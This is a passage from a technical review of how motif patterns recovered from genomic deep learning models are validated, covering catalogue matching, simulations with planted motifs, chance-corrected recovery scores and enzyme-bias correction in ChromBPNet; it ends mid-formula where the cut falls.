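Suppose a pattern has a six-base core with 1.5 bits at each position and 12 flanking positions on each side with 0.05 bits each. The total is 10.2 bits, so trimming can remove up to 5%, or 0.51 bits, from each end. This removes ten positions from each end and leaves a ten-base pattern. If a 30-base pattern comes from a repeated element and has 2 bits at every position, the total is 60 bits, and trimming removes only one position from each end, leaving 28. The researchers manually removed patterns that clearly came from repeats.

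Trimming by the contribution weight matrix would handle the repeat better because only the stretches that affect the output have large entries. The choice of matrix also affects the comparison. In the earlier example of four seqlets, the most frequent bases spell CGATG, while the largest contributions spell GATA. A search with the frequency matrix would give weight to a C that has no effect on the network and could miss the resemblance to GATA motifs.

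Motif catalogues contain frequency matrices, and Tomtom takes columns of probabilities as input. A CWM can have negative entries, and its columns do not add up to 1, so many analysts search with the pattern's frequency matrix and use the CWM only for trimming or display. For JASPAR's deep-learning collection, Ovek Baydar and colleagues instead used a program called MotifCompendium to compare the CWMs themselves with reference frequency matrices.

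The cutoff can change the result more than either of these choices. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares two motif finders, DALE and STREME, on 119 transcription factors and reports the share with a JASPAR match under several rules:

| Rule for a match | DALE | STREME |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | 94% | 87% |
| E-value below 0.05 | 78% | 74% |
| E-value below 0.001 | 46% | 43% |
| Top five, q-value below 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
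| Top one, q-value below 0.001 and at least 70% overlap | 50% | 62% |

DALE's success rate ranges from 46% to 100% across the rules, and the last rule reverses the ranking of DALE and STREME. The paper attributes the reversal to STREME's motifs being wider, and so overlapping more of the reference, rather than more correct. That may well be right, but a reader who saw only one row could not tell that the ranking depends on the rule.

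Other studies accept much weaker matches. *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome* (2025) used a q-value cutoff of 0.5 and a minimum overlap of 15 positions. At that cutoff, up to half of the accepted matches could be false. This may be acceptable for a list of candidates to test in the laboratory, but not for claiming that a network has learned a certain number of known motifs. *Deep Motif* used the same cutoff for its 36 matches out of 57.

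Even a significant match to the right motif can be uninformative. *Diversity Preservation* notes that a generic pattern can match many motifs, with the true one far down the list. It therefore also reports a stricter score that counts only the five closest matches, though it calls the cutoff of five arbitrary.

### Voting over groups of motifs

In the individual-genomes study, each of a pattern's five best Tomtom matches counted as a weighted vote for the JASPAR cluster it belonged to. The vote was meant to keep essentially the same pattern from getting different names in two people.

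In an example with invented weights, the best match gets 5 votes, the next 4, and so on down to 1. If all five matches for one person's pattern are in cluster A, A wins 15 to 0. If the best match for another person's pattern is in cluster B but the other four are in A, A still wins 10 to 5, whereas naming the pattern after its best match would give B.

The vote makes names more stable, but no more specific than a cluster. If the right motif is missing from the catalogue, all five candidates are wrong and the vote can't correct them. The vote also favours large clusters, since they can fill more of the five places.

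Separately, the researchers grouped the patterns themselves into 61 clusters and split one cluster in two. Filtering by hand left 34 motifs for 24 groups of transcription factors. The labels therefore name groups, such as "ETS" and "IRF", which is about as specific as the matches allow.

### Comparison with older motif finders

Besides consulting catalogues, one can run a motif finder that uses no network on the same DNA and check whether its motifs match the recovered patterns. Tseng and colleagues compared TF-MoDISco with MEME, HOMER and DiChIPMunk. HOMER looks for motifs that are more common in bound regions than in other DNA, and DiChIPMunk models pairs of neighbouring bases instead of single ones. The data published with their study, *Neural motif discovery manuscript reports* (2022), include a report for each transcription factor they analysed.

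For each motif from the older tools, Tseng and colleagues found the most similar TF-MoDISco pattern and the most similar JASPAR motif. TF-MoDISco had recovered many of the older tools' motifs. The recovered motifs that were not in JASPAR tended to be repetitive, low-complexity sequences. Tseng and colleagues judged that motifs resembling a JASPAR motif but lacking a TF-MoDISco counterpart tended to be spurious.

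One experiment shows why that judgement is hard to check. HOMER found 19 motifs, of which ten had a TF-MoDISco counterpart, four resembled only a JASPAR motif, and five resembled neither. Ten may be an overestimate, because one TF-MoDISco pattern was the closest counterpart of two quite different motifs, one for CTCF and one for YY1. The HOMER motif that most closely matched any JASPAR motif, the one for NFYC, had no TF-MoDISco counterpart.

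The NFY motif is unlikely to be a chance resemblance. NFY sites are common near the starts of genes, where many other factors also bind. HOMER will report them if they are more frequent in the bound regions, whether or not they help the network predict binding. The network may not have used them, or TF-MoDISco may have missed them, and comparing lists of motifs cannot show which happened.

Tseng and colleagues also ran the older tools on seqlets instead of whole bound regions, and reported that this generally gave them a large advantage. They support this by showing the motifs side by side, without any scores. In one of the reports, MEME found five motifs with E-values below 10⁻⁶ in the bound regions but only one or two in the seqlets, depending on which of the network's outputs the seqlets came from.

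It makes sense that MEME returns a shorter list when it runs on seqlets, because they leave out most of the DNA that has little effect on the network and so contain fewer irrelevant motifs. A shorter list is not necessarily better. The change also suggests that much of TF-MoDISco's advantage over older tools comes from the attribution scores and not from its clustering. However, MEME is no longer an independent check when it runs on seqlets, since any error in the scores affects both programs.

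TF-MoDISco does not always perform best. *Cross‐Species Prediction* found that motifs read from the networks' first-layer filters matched known motifs better than TF-MoDISco's patterns did. It suggests that TF-MoDISco had too little data, because the analysis used only positive sequences from the test set. This explanation fits with the minimum cluster size described earlier, but the paper did not test it by adding more sequences.

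### When the reference is not independent

A match is stronger evidence if the reference motif comes from a different kind of experiment than the network's training data, but often both come from the same kind. *HOCOMOCO in 2024* (2024) describes motifs derived from 14,183 ChIP-seq experiments and 2,554 HT-SELEX experiments, and many networks are also trained on ChIP-seq data. If ChIP-seq repeatedly recovers another protein's motif along with the target's, both the catalogue and the network may wrongly link that motif to the target, and the two will match despite the error.

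Curation can add to the problem. HOCOMOCO's curators had more than 400,000 candidate motifs and annotated them partly by their similarity to known ones. This is a sensible way to remove artefacts, but it makes unusual motifs less likely to enter the catalogue. The catalogues also share motifs. JASPAR's curators considered motifs from HOCOMOCO and CIS-BP, and both JASPAR and HOCOMOCO recently added motifs from the Codebook project, the survey of poorly characterised factors by Jolma and colleagues. A pattern that matches motifs in both JASPAR and HOCOMOCO may therefore be supported by only one experiment.

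JASPAR's deep-learning collection has a similar limitation, which Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge. They validated the networks' patterns by matching them to existing frequency matrices. The patterns closely resemble known motifs partly because of how the researchers selected them, so the resemblance should not count as evidence that TF-MoDISco is accurate.

Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, avoided some of this circularity by testing motifs on types of experiment other than those used to derive them. They analysed 4,237 experiments on 394 proteins, most of them poorly studied, using the same five types of experiment as HOCOMOCO. Ten motif finders produced 219,939 matrices, and the researchers measured how well each matrix recognised bound DNA in held-out data.

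For each kind of test data, this table shows which tool most often produced the best motif:

| Test data | Motifs from the same kind of experiment | Motifs from the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| ChIP-seq | Dimont | Dimont |
| GHT-SELEX | Dimont | ChIPMunk |
| HT-SELEX | ProBound | Dimont |
| SMiLE-seq | ChIPMunk | Dimont |
| Protein-binding microarray | Dimont | MEME |

The best-performing tool changes in four of the five rows. Vorontsov and colleagues explain that a tool can do well on data of the same kind partly by capturing the experiment's own biases. To work on data from a different experiment, a motif has to describe something more general. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some developers ran their own tools, while other people ran MEME and HOMER.

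Known motifs still played a part in this benchmark. Before the main comparison, experts decided which experiments had worked, and approved 1,462 datasets covering 236 proteins. An experiment could pass by yielding a high-scoring motif that was similar across platforms or to the motifs of related factors. The experts also used known motifs to exclude "passengers", motifs that turn up in many unrelated experiments. A protein with an unusual motif could still pass if several platforms agreed on it, but not if only one platform had worked.

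TF-MoDISco was not among the ten tools in the benchmark, but the same test would work for its patterns. One could take a pattern from a network trained on ChIP-seq and measure how well it identifies the DNA that the protein binds in HT-SELEX, without using a catalogue. A simpler precaution is to choose reference motifs from other experiments. HOCOMOCO makes this easy because each motif's identifier includes the kinds of experiment it came from.

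### Patterns without a match, and motifs without a pattern

A pattern that matches nothing may be a motif that nobody has recorded. This is less likely now that the catalogues include the Codebook motifs, but they still lack many motifs for pairs of factors. When two factors bind side by side, they can prefer a sequence that is not simply their two motifs joined together. *DNA-guided transcription factor interactions extend human gene regulatory code* (2025) reports a screen of more than 58,000 pairs of human factors, which found 1,131 composite motifs that differ markedly from those of the individual factors. It estimates that the screen found between 18% and 47% of all the motifs that pairs of human factors form, so more than half are probably still unknown.

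A search of JASPAR's CORE collection alone will miss even some known composites. Ovek Baydar and colleagues could confirm only a few of the paired motifs from such experiments, and they put most of the ones they added to JASPAR in its UNVALIDATED collection.

An unmatched pattern may also be an artefact, such as part of a repeated element, a bias of the experiment or a cluster that mixes two motifs. A faint pattern may still be real. Vorontsov and colleagues found that a motif's information content did not predict how well it performed, and that many motifs with low information content described binding well across different kinds of experiment. More useful checks are whether the pattern's sites lie in repeats and whether the pattern reappears in networks trained on other types of data.

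Sometimes a known motif that the analyst expects is missing from the patterns. The cell may not use it, the pattern-finding program may have dropped it, or the network may never have learned it. The last is a particular risk for motifs that matter in only a few cell types. In *Current genomic deep learning models display decreased performance*, Kathail, Shuai and colleagues (2024) tested Enformer, a large network that predicts thousands of tracks. The median correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.76 in regions that are accessible in most cell types, but 0.10 in the most cell-type-specific regions. If a network predicts such regions that badly, the absence of a motif from its patterns is weak evidence that the cell doesn't use it.

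## Tests with planted motifs, and correction for chance

Nobody has a complete list of the motifs that matter in real DNA, so comparing patterns with a catalogue cannot give a definite count of errors. To get one, researchers generate random DNA sequences, plant motifs in them, and label each sequence by a rule, such as "contains both a GATA1 and a TAL1 site". They then train a network to predict the labels and check whether its attribution scores, or the patterns recovered from them, match the motifs in the rule.

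### Counting misses and false patterns

Recall is the share of planted motifs that have a matching pattern, and precision is the share of patterns that match a planted motif. Suppose five motifs determine the labels and a tool returns eight patterns. Three match no planted motif, and the other five cover only four motifs because two of them match the same one. Recall is then 80%. Precision is 63% if the duplicate counts as correct and 50% if it doesn't, so a study has to state its rule for duplicates. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* avoids the choice by listing how many times each method found each motif and how similar the closest pattern was.

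Some experimenters also plant decoys, motifs unrelated to the label. *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* used 120,000 random sequences. The 40,000 positive sequences contained motifs for both SIX5 and ELF1, and each negative sequence contained only one of the two. The whole dataset also contained randomly placed motifs for TAL1 and AP3 as decoys. A program that looks for frequent strings could reasonably report all four motifs. Patterns recovered from attribution scores should include only SIX5 and ELF1, so a TAL1 pattern would count as false even though the motif is in the data.

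A strict count includes chance copies of a motif in the random DNA as errors, even if the network responds to them. The same was true in the earlier test of seqlet callers with planted MYC sites.

### When the network missed the motif

A planted motif can be missing from the results even if the attribution method and TF-MoDISco both worked perfectly, because the network may never have learned it. Suppose every positive sequence contains motifs A and B, and no negative sequence contains either. A network that detects only A will label every sequence correctly. B will be correctly missing from the patterns found, because the network doesn't use it.

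The design with SIX5 and ELF1 prevents this. If half of the negatives contain each motif, a network that detects only SIX5 will mislabel 40,000 of the 120,000 sequences. The networks in that study classified the test sequences perfectly, so they must have detected both motifs. High accuracy shows that a network detected every motif only if the sequences cannot be classified accurately without all of them.

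*seqgra* describes software for testing the networks themselves. The software simulates data from a rule, trains networks on the data, and identifies which architectures can recover the rule. It can also measure how performance depends on training set size and the complexity of the rule.

One could test TF-MoDISco separately by giving it ideal attribution scores, high at the planted motifs and zero everywhere else. If it still missed a motif, the cause would be in the program itself, for example its minimum cluster size. But most published simulations stop before clustering and only check whether attribution scores are high at the planted sites.

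### The TAL1 and GATA1 simulation

For the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 bases. A quarter of them contained sites for both GATA1 and TAL1, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. A sequence could have up to three sites for each motif. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting the two together.

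In each test sequence, the researchers found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution scores under each match. Because they knew the rule, they could specify what good scores would look like:

- TAL1 sites should score high on the TAL1 task and low on the GATA1 task, and the reverse for GATA1 sites.
- Both kinds of site should score high on the joint task, and higher still when the other motif is present.
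- Strong matches should score higher than weak ones.

They compared DeepLIFT with gradient × input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs that change gradually from the reference to the actual sequence.

Guided backpropagation gave TAL1 sites positive scores on the GATA1 task, and its scores on the joint task were no higher when both motifs were present. With both guided backpropagation and gradient × input, scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, so a chance CAGTTG, which resembles TAL1's CAGATG, could score too high.

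Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all had a different problem. On the joint task, they sometimes gave a strong TAL1 site a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both motifs. A small example shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the strengths of the two motifs, and suppose the network detects the pair by computing the smaller of the two:

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

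If a = 3, b = 2 and both are 0 in the reference, the output is 2. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier for the "max" step is 1. The first motif contributes 3 directly and −3 through the "max" step, so its total is 0 and the second motif gets all the credit.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule fixes this by treating positive and negative inputs to a step separately and averaging each one's effect over the two orders in which they could be added. The input of +3 raises the "max" step by 3 if added first and by 1 if added after the −2, for an average of 2. The input of −2 changes the step by 0 if added first and by −2 if added second, for an average of −1. The first motif now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the second also gets 1.

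With RevealCancel, DeepLIFT missed none of the strong TAL1 sites on the joint task. Using RevealCancel only in the last, fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel everywhere. These results come from one network and two motifs in short random sequences, which are much simpler than real regulatory DNA.

### Simulations closer to real DNA

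A simple simulation can make a poor method look good. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) built harder simulations from measurements of DNA accessibility in five human cell lines. For each cell line, the positive set came from 400-base regions accessible in that line, and the negative set came from regions accessible only in other cells.

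They ran HOMER to find motifs that were more common in the positive regions, and located every instance of these motifs in both the positive and negative regions. They then shuffled each positive sequence, preserving how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurs, and put the motif instances back in their original places. For each negative sequence, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive one and inserted the negative region's own motif instances. This gave both sets a similar background, so the network could not use the proportion of G and C as a shortcut. Finally, they scanned the new sequences and added any motif instances that the shuffling had created by chance to the list of instances.

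These sequences keep the positions and combinations of motifs found in real DNA. The negatives contain motifs too, so the network has to learn more than whether a motif is present.

Prakash and colleagues retrained two published networks, Beluga and Basset, on each dataset. They also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that compares sequences by the gapped k-mers they share. They tested 19 attribution algorithms on 10,000 sequences per cell line, measuring how well each one ranked motif positions above the rest. Their main findings were:

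- DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by *in silico* mutagenesis.
- DeepLIFT did better with shuffled sequences as references than with average base frequencies or all zeros. Adding more shuffled references helped up to about 20.
- Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than plain gradient × input, probably because the intermediate inputs contain fractions of bases, which the network never saw in training.
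- A method based on GradCAM, a technique from image recognition, did poorly, especially on Beluga.

GradCAM had done well in another group's simulation, where the network only had to detect TAL1 sites. It gives each first-layer filter a single weight for the whole sequence, which works if one filter can detect the six-base core of the TAL1 motif by itself. In the harder datasets, a filter's importance depends on where it responds and on which other filters respond nearby, and a single weight cannot represent this.

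The networks did not fully learn the harder task. Their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, so some of the low scores at planted motifs probably come from the networks rather than from the attribution methods. Mutagenesis's second place is also hard to interpret. Mutating one base may do too little damage to a site, which would make its scores too low. But some planted instances may also have had no effect in their context, in which case the low scores were correct and the ground truth was wrong. Prakash and colleagues suggest using such datasets to find which motifs networks tend to miss.

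### Accurate networks with poor attribution scores

Beluga was more accurate than Basset in this study and produced the best attribution scores. Part of that advantage may come from the test sequences, which were the ones Beluga most confidently classified as positive. More accurate models do not always produce better attribution scores.

In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) planted three to five motifs in each sequence. Positive sequences used only motifs from a core set of five (CEBPB, GABPA, MAX, SP1 and YY1), while negative sequences drew from a pool of those five and 100 others. The networks therefore had to learn which motifs mattered and how many were needed.

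Koo and Ploenzke trained a shallow and a deep network on this task and varied the first layer's activation function, the nonlinear step that follows a filter. They then measured how well the attribution scores separated planted positions from the others.

Both networks classified the sequences about equally well, the deep one slightly better. But despite its high accuracy, the deep network with a sigmoid activation, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, had much worse attribution scores than the shallow network. Choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant picking the one whose scores were worse at locating motifs.

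An exponential activation gave the best scores in both networks. It turns strong matches into very large values, so the network has to suppress weak background matches before the activation. On Koo and Eddy's earlier data with 12 planted motifs, about 95% of first-layer filters matched a planted motif when the activation was exponential, even in networks with narrow pooling, where almost none matched with ordinary activations.

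*In silico* mutagenesis gave more reliable scores here than DeepSHAP, a close relative of DeepLIFT, whereas DeepLIFT did better than mutagenesis in the simulations of Prakash and colleagues. Rankings of attribution methods therefore do not reliably hold from one simulation to another. Koo and Ploenzke did not cluster the scores into patterns, but TF-MoDISco builds its patterns from such scores, so poorer scores would presumably lead to poorer patterns.

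### Easy checks and harder ones

Developers often include a small test with planted motifs to check that new software works. The test for *DeepGeSeq*, for example, uses four motifs in random DNA. In *mLS-GKM*, Howard and Harmston (2026) continued such a test as far as the patterns that TF-MoDISco finds, using attribution scores from a support vector machine instead of a network.

One test of TF-MoDISco used three classes of 15,000 random sequences, each 500 bases long. Every sequence in a class contained one to three copies of that class's string: GTAAACA, GGGGAGGGG or CTTATCG. These are simplified versions of the motifs for FOXK2, SP1 and GATA2. TF-MoDISco recovered all three with its default settings.

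TF-MoDISco was likely to pass this test, though a failure would have suggested a bug. All copies of a string are identical, so TF-MoDISco does not have to group variants of a motif. There are no decoys, the three strings are very different, and each has thousands of copies. The result is good evidence that the steps of the pipeline work together, but weak evidence that it can find rare or variable motifs.

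*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that makes it easier to increase the difficulty of tests gradually. Users can set the length and information content of the motifs, their positions, orientations and spacing, and which ones tend to occur together. The software records where it put each site. It can also plant motifs in real DNA or mask those already there.

As a demonstration, Ferenc and colleagues varied the length and information content of planted motifs and tried to find them with RSAT, a set of motif-finding programs that do not use a network. RSAT consistently found long, well-defined motifs. The lower limits were a length of six bases, which matched a setting the researchers had chosen, and an average of 1.4 bits per position, roughly the information content of a position where one base occurs 90% of the time. RSAT could also find short motifs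 that were well defined and vague motifs that were long.

They did not test TF-MoDISco, but the same procedure would work for it. One could also vary the number of sites per motif to see how rare a motif can be before the limits on cluster size and number of seqlets remove it from the results.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Even an attribution method that ignores the sequence will sometimes give its highest scores to a motif by chance. Interpreting a recovery score therefore requires knowing what such a method would score on average.

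Zhou and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods included a recovery score for real DNA, based on known binding sites from the UniBind database. For a site of length L, they found the stretch of L bases with the highest total attribution and calculated what fraction of the site it covered. On one of their networks, the median fraction was above 0.5 for the factor CTCF, between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1, and near zero for SP1 and TBP.

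Han and Kim (2026) work out the chance level for this score in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*. If the input has N bases, the stretch can start at N − L + 1 positions, which are assumed to be equally likely. With a three-base site in the middle of a ten-base input, five of the eight possible starts overlap the site, by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 bases, and the other three miss it. The average overlap is 9/8 = 1.125 bases, or 0.375 of the site.

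In general, the overlaps add up to L², so the average fraction is

chance level = L / (N − L + 1)

For CTCF, L is 19 and N is 512, so the chance level is 19/494 = 0.0385. For MAX, whose motif is 10 bases long, it is 0.0199. An uninformative method would therefore score almost twice as high on CTCF as on MAX because the motif is longer. The 268 factors that Han and Kim took from UniBind have motifs of 6 to 21 bases, so their chance levels range from 0.0118 to 0.0427, a 3.6-fold spread.

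Binding sites in real test sets are usually near the middle of the input, because researchers centre the sequences on them. A method that merely favoured the middle would therefore score above the chance level given by the formula. To account for this, Han and Kim also estimated a positional chance level by simulation, using the start positions of sites in the data. For CTCF, this level is 0.0697.

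They then adjust the raw score s for the chance level π:

adjusted score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. CTCF's raw score of 0.586 becomes (0.586 − 0.0697)/(1 − 0.0697) = 0.555.

### What the correction changes

Han and Kim applied the correction to five factors, with attribution scores from integrated gradients:

| Factor | Motif length | Chance by formula | Positional chance | Raw score | Adjusted score |
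|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 |

Zhou and colleagues chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases, GATA1 to test whether methods can locate a short motif, and SP1 and TBP to test whether base composition misleads them. Han and Kim conclude that this three-way grouping no longer holds after the correction. GATA1 has the second-highest adjusted score, ahead of one of the easy cases, while SP1 and TBP are at chance. Han and Kim treat the small negative values as uninformative, not as a sign that the scores avoid the motif.

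The conclusion about SP1 and TBP is convincing, because a raw score of 0.01, which might suggest slight success, is no better than chance. The correction matters less for GATA1, which already had the second-highest raw score. Zhou and colleagues also reported similar results for GATA1 and MAX, so it was already unclear whether GATA1 had done worse than both easy cases. Han and Kim's paper is also inconsistent about the source of the scores in the table. It mostly attributes them to the researchers' own networks, but its list of limitations describes them as readings from a published plot.

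As a check, Han and Kim divided values read from Zhou and colleagues' plot by the chance level from the formula. The ratios were 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1, compared with 1.4 for SP1 and 1.5 for TBP. Ratios favour short motifs, so similar ratios don't necessarily mean similar recovery. Perfect recovery would give a ratio of 26 for CTCF and 50 for MAX. When the same values are converted to adjusted scores, CTCF gets about 0.57, while MAX and GATA1 get a little under 0.3. The choice of correction can therefore affect the comparison as much as the decision to correct for chance.

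Scores also vary between training runs, which is another reason for caution. Over five runs, the adjusted score ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 for CTCF and from 0.27 to 0.49 for GATA1. GATA1's first three runs were within 0.01 of each other, and the wide range appeared only with the last two. MAX ranged from 0.28 to 0.33 over three runs, so a single run could rank GATA1 above or below MAX. The gap between these three factors and the two at chance is much larger than the variation between runs.

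The networks' accuracy barely changed between runs, which supports Koo and Ploenzke's finding that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of attribution scores.

Comparing a result with chance can also make it look better. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between attribution methods by comparing their 20 highest-scoring positions. The best pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, which they presented as disagreement on more than half of the most important positions. Han and Kim give an expected similarity of 0.020 for two random sets of 20 positions out of 512, so the pair's similarity was about 25 times the chance level.

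### Checking the task first

Han and Kim propose two checks to run before computing any attribution scores. One tests whether the network needs the order of the bases. The researcher shuffles the positive sequences, preserving the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, and runs the network on them. If the shuffled sequences score as high as the originals, the network can do the task without intact motifs, and the researcher should not expect any attribution method to find them.

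They also compared each network with a simple classifier that uses only the frequencies of short strings, and ran the networks on completely random DNA. The other check is to mask the whole input by replacing every base with N, the symbol for an unknown base. In this table, the network's lead is the difference in area under the ROC curve, and the other columns give the average predicted probability of binding:

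| Factor | Network's lead over string frequencies | Real binding regions | Random DNA | Fully masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.596 |
| GATA1 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.060 |
| MAX | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.032 |
| TBP | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.187 |
| SP1 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.200 |

For TBP and SP1, random DNA scores higher than real binding regions, and string frequencies alone do nearly as well as the network. Han and Kim conclude that the networks were not using the motif for these factors, so the attribution scores did not fail. Planted tests can show the same gap between the motif in the data and what the network uses, though in those tests someone designed the rule.

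The networks may score random DNA so highly because it contains many CG pairs. This pair of bases is common near the starts of genes, where TBP and SP1 often bind, but rare in most human DNA. Overall G and C content does not explain the result, since it barely separated the positive and negative sequences.

Random DNA sequences scored almost as high as real MAX regions, yet the attribution scores still found the MAX motif well above chance. A network can evidently respond to both the motif and the general composition of a sequence, so a high score on random DNA is a reason for caution but isn't decisive.

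The masking check matters for deletion curves, a common way to test attribution scores. The tester masks the highest-scoring positions step by step and records how quickly the prediction falls. This test makes sense only if a fully masked input gets a negative prediction. For CTCF, the fully masked input scores 0.596, above the 0.5 threshold for a positive prediction.

CTCF's curve also moved in the wrong direction. The prediction started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 masked positions, and then rose to 0.767 after 128. Masking random positions lowered the prediction more at the first step, to 0.401. The network seems to react to the Ns themselves, so the area under this curve doesn't measure how good the attribution scores are.

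Masking causes a further problem in DNABERT-2, one of the two networks Han and Kim used. DNABERT-2 reads DNA in pieces of several bases, and masking single bases breaks up these pieces. A 512-base input is divided into about 112 pieces before masking and 186 after 50 positions are replaced with Ns. The prediction can then change because the sequence is divided differently, even if the masked bases were unimportant.

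### Correcting a whole list of motifs

Han and Kim's score measures whether attribution scores coincide with known sites. It does not involve clustering, so a high adjusted score does not guarantee that TF-MoDISco will turn those sites into a correct pattern. Judging a list of patterns would require a chance level for the entire pipeline.

A simple formula is unlikely to give the number of chance matches, because that number depends on how many patterns the program returns, how long and well defined they are, how many motifs the experimenter planted, and how strict the matching rule is. It is more practical to run the whole pipeline many times on attribution scores that carry no information about the motifs and count the planted motifs it appears to find each time.

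Suppose that an experimenter plants 12 motifs and compares two tools, with these invented results:

| Tool | Motifs found | Average found by chance | Raw recall | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which returns 100 patterns | 9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| B, which returns 15 patterns | 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Tool A has higher recall, partly because it makes more guesses. After adjustment with the same formula as before, tool B's recall is slightly higher. Precision needs its own correction, because some meaningless patterns will match a planted motif by chance and count as correct.

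It is better to produce the uninformative scores by training the same network on the same sequences with shuffled labels, then computing its attribution scores in the usual way, than by rearranging existing scores. The pipeline then gets realistic scores from a network that had no rule to learn. Shuffling existing scores position by position would make the test too easy, because it would destroy the tendency of high scores to occur next to each other. Moving a sequence's whole table of hypothetical scores to a different place would preserve that tendency, but the table would still contain the shape of the motif, and TF-MoDISco could recover it.

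According to the theory in *Towards a theoretical understanding of false positives in DNA motif finding* (2010), chance motifs are weaker when there are more sequences to align and when the sequences are shorter. In ten sequences of 1,000 bases, they can be as strong as some real motifs. A TF-MoDISco pattern averages at least 30 seqlets of 41 bases, which should make chance patterns weaker. But the program selects those seqlets from thousands because they resemble each other, and this selection makes chance patterns stronger than they would be in a fixed set of sequences.

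An experimenter who plants the motifs knows which one each seqlet contains, and so can also test the clustering directly. The adjusted Rand index, from which Han and Kim took the form of their correction, is designed for this. It counts the pairs of seqlets that are together in both the program's clusters and the true ones, or apart in both, and subtracts the agreement expected from random groups of the same sizes. Seqlets that contain no motif have no correct cluster, so they would need to be counted separately.

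## Testing whether the network uses a recovered pattern

A catalogue match shows that a pattern resembles a motif that some protein binds, but not that the network's predictions depend on the pattern. Testing for that dependence is a test of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network uses. A network can use a pattern that does not reflect real biology. If the training data contain a measurement error that depends on the DNA sequence, a network can predict the data better by learning the error, and a faithful tool should then report it as a pattern.

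Researchers can test faithfulness entirely on a computer by changing the DNA sequence and recording how the network's output changes. Evidence about the biology has to come from outside the network.

### Enzyme preferences that look like motifs

The two common experiments for measuring DNA accessibility both use an enzyme. In DNase-seq, DNase-I cuts exposed DNA. In ATAC-seq, Tn5 inserts short pieces of known DNA into it. Researchers then count the cuts or insertions at each base. Both enzymes prefer some sequences to others, so the counts reflect the enzyme's preferences as well as the proteins on the DNA.

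*ChromBPNet* reports that these preferences appeared as patterns. The researchers trained an enlarged version of BPNet on data from K562, a leukaemia cell line. For each 1,000-base region, the network predicts the total count and the profile, which is how the counts are distributed along the region. The researchers computed attribution scores for each output in 30,000 accessible regions and ran TF-MoDISco separately on the two sets of scores.

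With ATAC-seq data, the patterns for the total count matched factors known to open DNA in these cells. Several patterns for the profile matched no known factor, and the most prominent of these resembled Tn5's sequence preference. With DNase-seq data, one profile pattern matched DNase-I's preference, but it was rarer and had less influence. The enzyme's preference did not appear among the patterns for the total count in either case, so a user who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

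TF-MoDISco correctly reported the Tn5 patterns, because the network needs them to predict where the insertions fall. Their exact form depended on how the researchers prepared the data. Software usually shifts the insertion positions by +4 bases on one strand and −5 on the other, to mark the centre of the enzyme. This leaves the strands misaligned by one base, and a simple network trained on this data learned a distorted version of Tn5's preference. Using shifts of +4 and −4 instead fixed the problem.

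ChromBPNet corrects for the enzyme by combining two networks. A small network first learns the enzyme's preferences from background regions, where the DNA is not accessible. The researchers then freeze it and train a larger network to explain the rest of the data. During this training, the model multiplies the two predicted profiles position by position. Afterwards, they use only the larger network's predictions.

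Suppose a bound protein protects the middle one of three positions, so that the profile without enzyme bias would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the enzyme's preferences are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 0.1 at every position, so the measured profile is flat and the protein's footprint is hidden. Using a smaller network to model the enzyme's preferences allows a larger one to recover the footprint.

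The researchers used TF-MoDISco to check both networks. Some background regions might contain weak binding sites, and if the small network learned real motifs from them, the correction would remove those motifs along with the bias. Whenever TF-MoDISco found a transcription factor motif in the small network, the researchers lowered the maximum count allowed in a background region and retrained the small network.

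They then checked the finished model on 30,000 accessible regions from GM12878, a line of B cells. Tn5 patterns dominated the uncorrected profile scores but were absent from the corrected ones, which instead contained motifs of transcription factors important in these cells. Two older correction programs, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, removed only part of the bias, as did a small network trained on purified DNA instead of background regions.

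Both checks rely on TF-MoDISco not finding a motif, and the low seqlet cap in these runs could have made it miss a rare one. An insertion test is more direct because it measures the network's response to a chosen pattern.

### Inserting a pattern into background DNA

The test has four steps:

1. Generate many background sequences that lack the pattern, and record the network's output for each.
2. Write the pattern into the middle of every background and run the network again.
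3. Subtract the first output from the second for each background.
4. Average the differences.

For N backgrounds b₁ to b_N and a network output f, the result is

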